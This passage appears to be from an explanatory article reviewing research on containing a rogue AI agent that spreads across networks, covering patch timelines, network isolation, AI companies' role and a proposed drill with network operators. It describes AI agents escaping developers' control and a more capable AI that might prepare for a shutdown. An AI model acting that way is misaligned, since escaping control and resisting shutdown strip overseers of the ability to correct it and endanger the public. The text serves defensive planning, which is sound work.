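Halstead and Righetti's research on software patches is more useful for planning containment. They think it plausible that users of widely used software install 90 percent of patches within two weeks to three months of their release. A country that blocked 99 percent of an agent's attempts to enter might gain almost two weeks, which could be just enough time to patch most office computers if everything went well. It would not be enough for TV boxes whose manufacturers never send updates.

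### Prevention, isolation and action by AI companies

These studies focus mostly on different stages of an outbreak. Vermeer prioritizes prevention, and Halstead and Righetti want companies to test whether their models can write elite exploits and to consider safeguards for those that can. Prevention avoids the damage a shutdown would cause, but it comes too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

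Somani and colleagues focus more on what AI developers could do after something goes wrong. Participants in RAND's exercise also thought the government would need help from AI companies, because most people who understand advanced models work there. AI developers and cloud companies can act without cutting off whole countries, but neither can reach a TV box in someone's home.

Gruetzemacher goes furthest in planning for an agent that has already left those companies' control. The proposal includes preparing networks so that governments could divide them in an emergency, and ensuring that food, power and medical supplies could cope with the disruption. Vermeer also thinks that local, regional and national responses coordinated beforehand between countries would work better than one country trying to shut down the whole internet.

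These approaches can work together. The main disagreement is about how much preparation can help once an AI has spread. Vermeer is pessimistic about today's tools, while Gruetzemacher expects that better engineering could make some seemingly hopeless situations recoverable. Preparation seems worth the effort against agents like those in the laboratory tests, because they spread over days and still depend on ordinary networks. The case for preparation is weaker against the far more capable AI in Vermeer's scenario, which might also prepare for a shutdown.

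The studies broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because a small group of people produced them. Vermeer also worked on RAND's exercise, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on Vermeer's other research. None of the studies tested a shutdown or a divided network.

Network operators and internet bodies have said little publicly in 2026 about what they would do against a rogue AI, although most of these plans rely on them to act. A drill with operators could answer some of the open questions without blocking any traffic. A government could contact the 100 networks with the most infected devices, ask each to isolate a fictional list of customers, and record how many replied, how long they took and how many refused.
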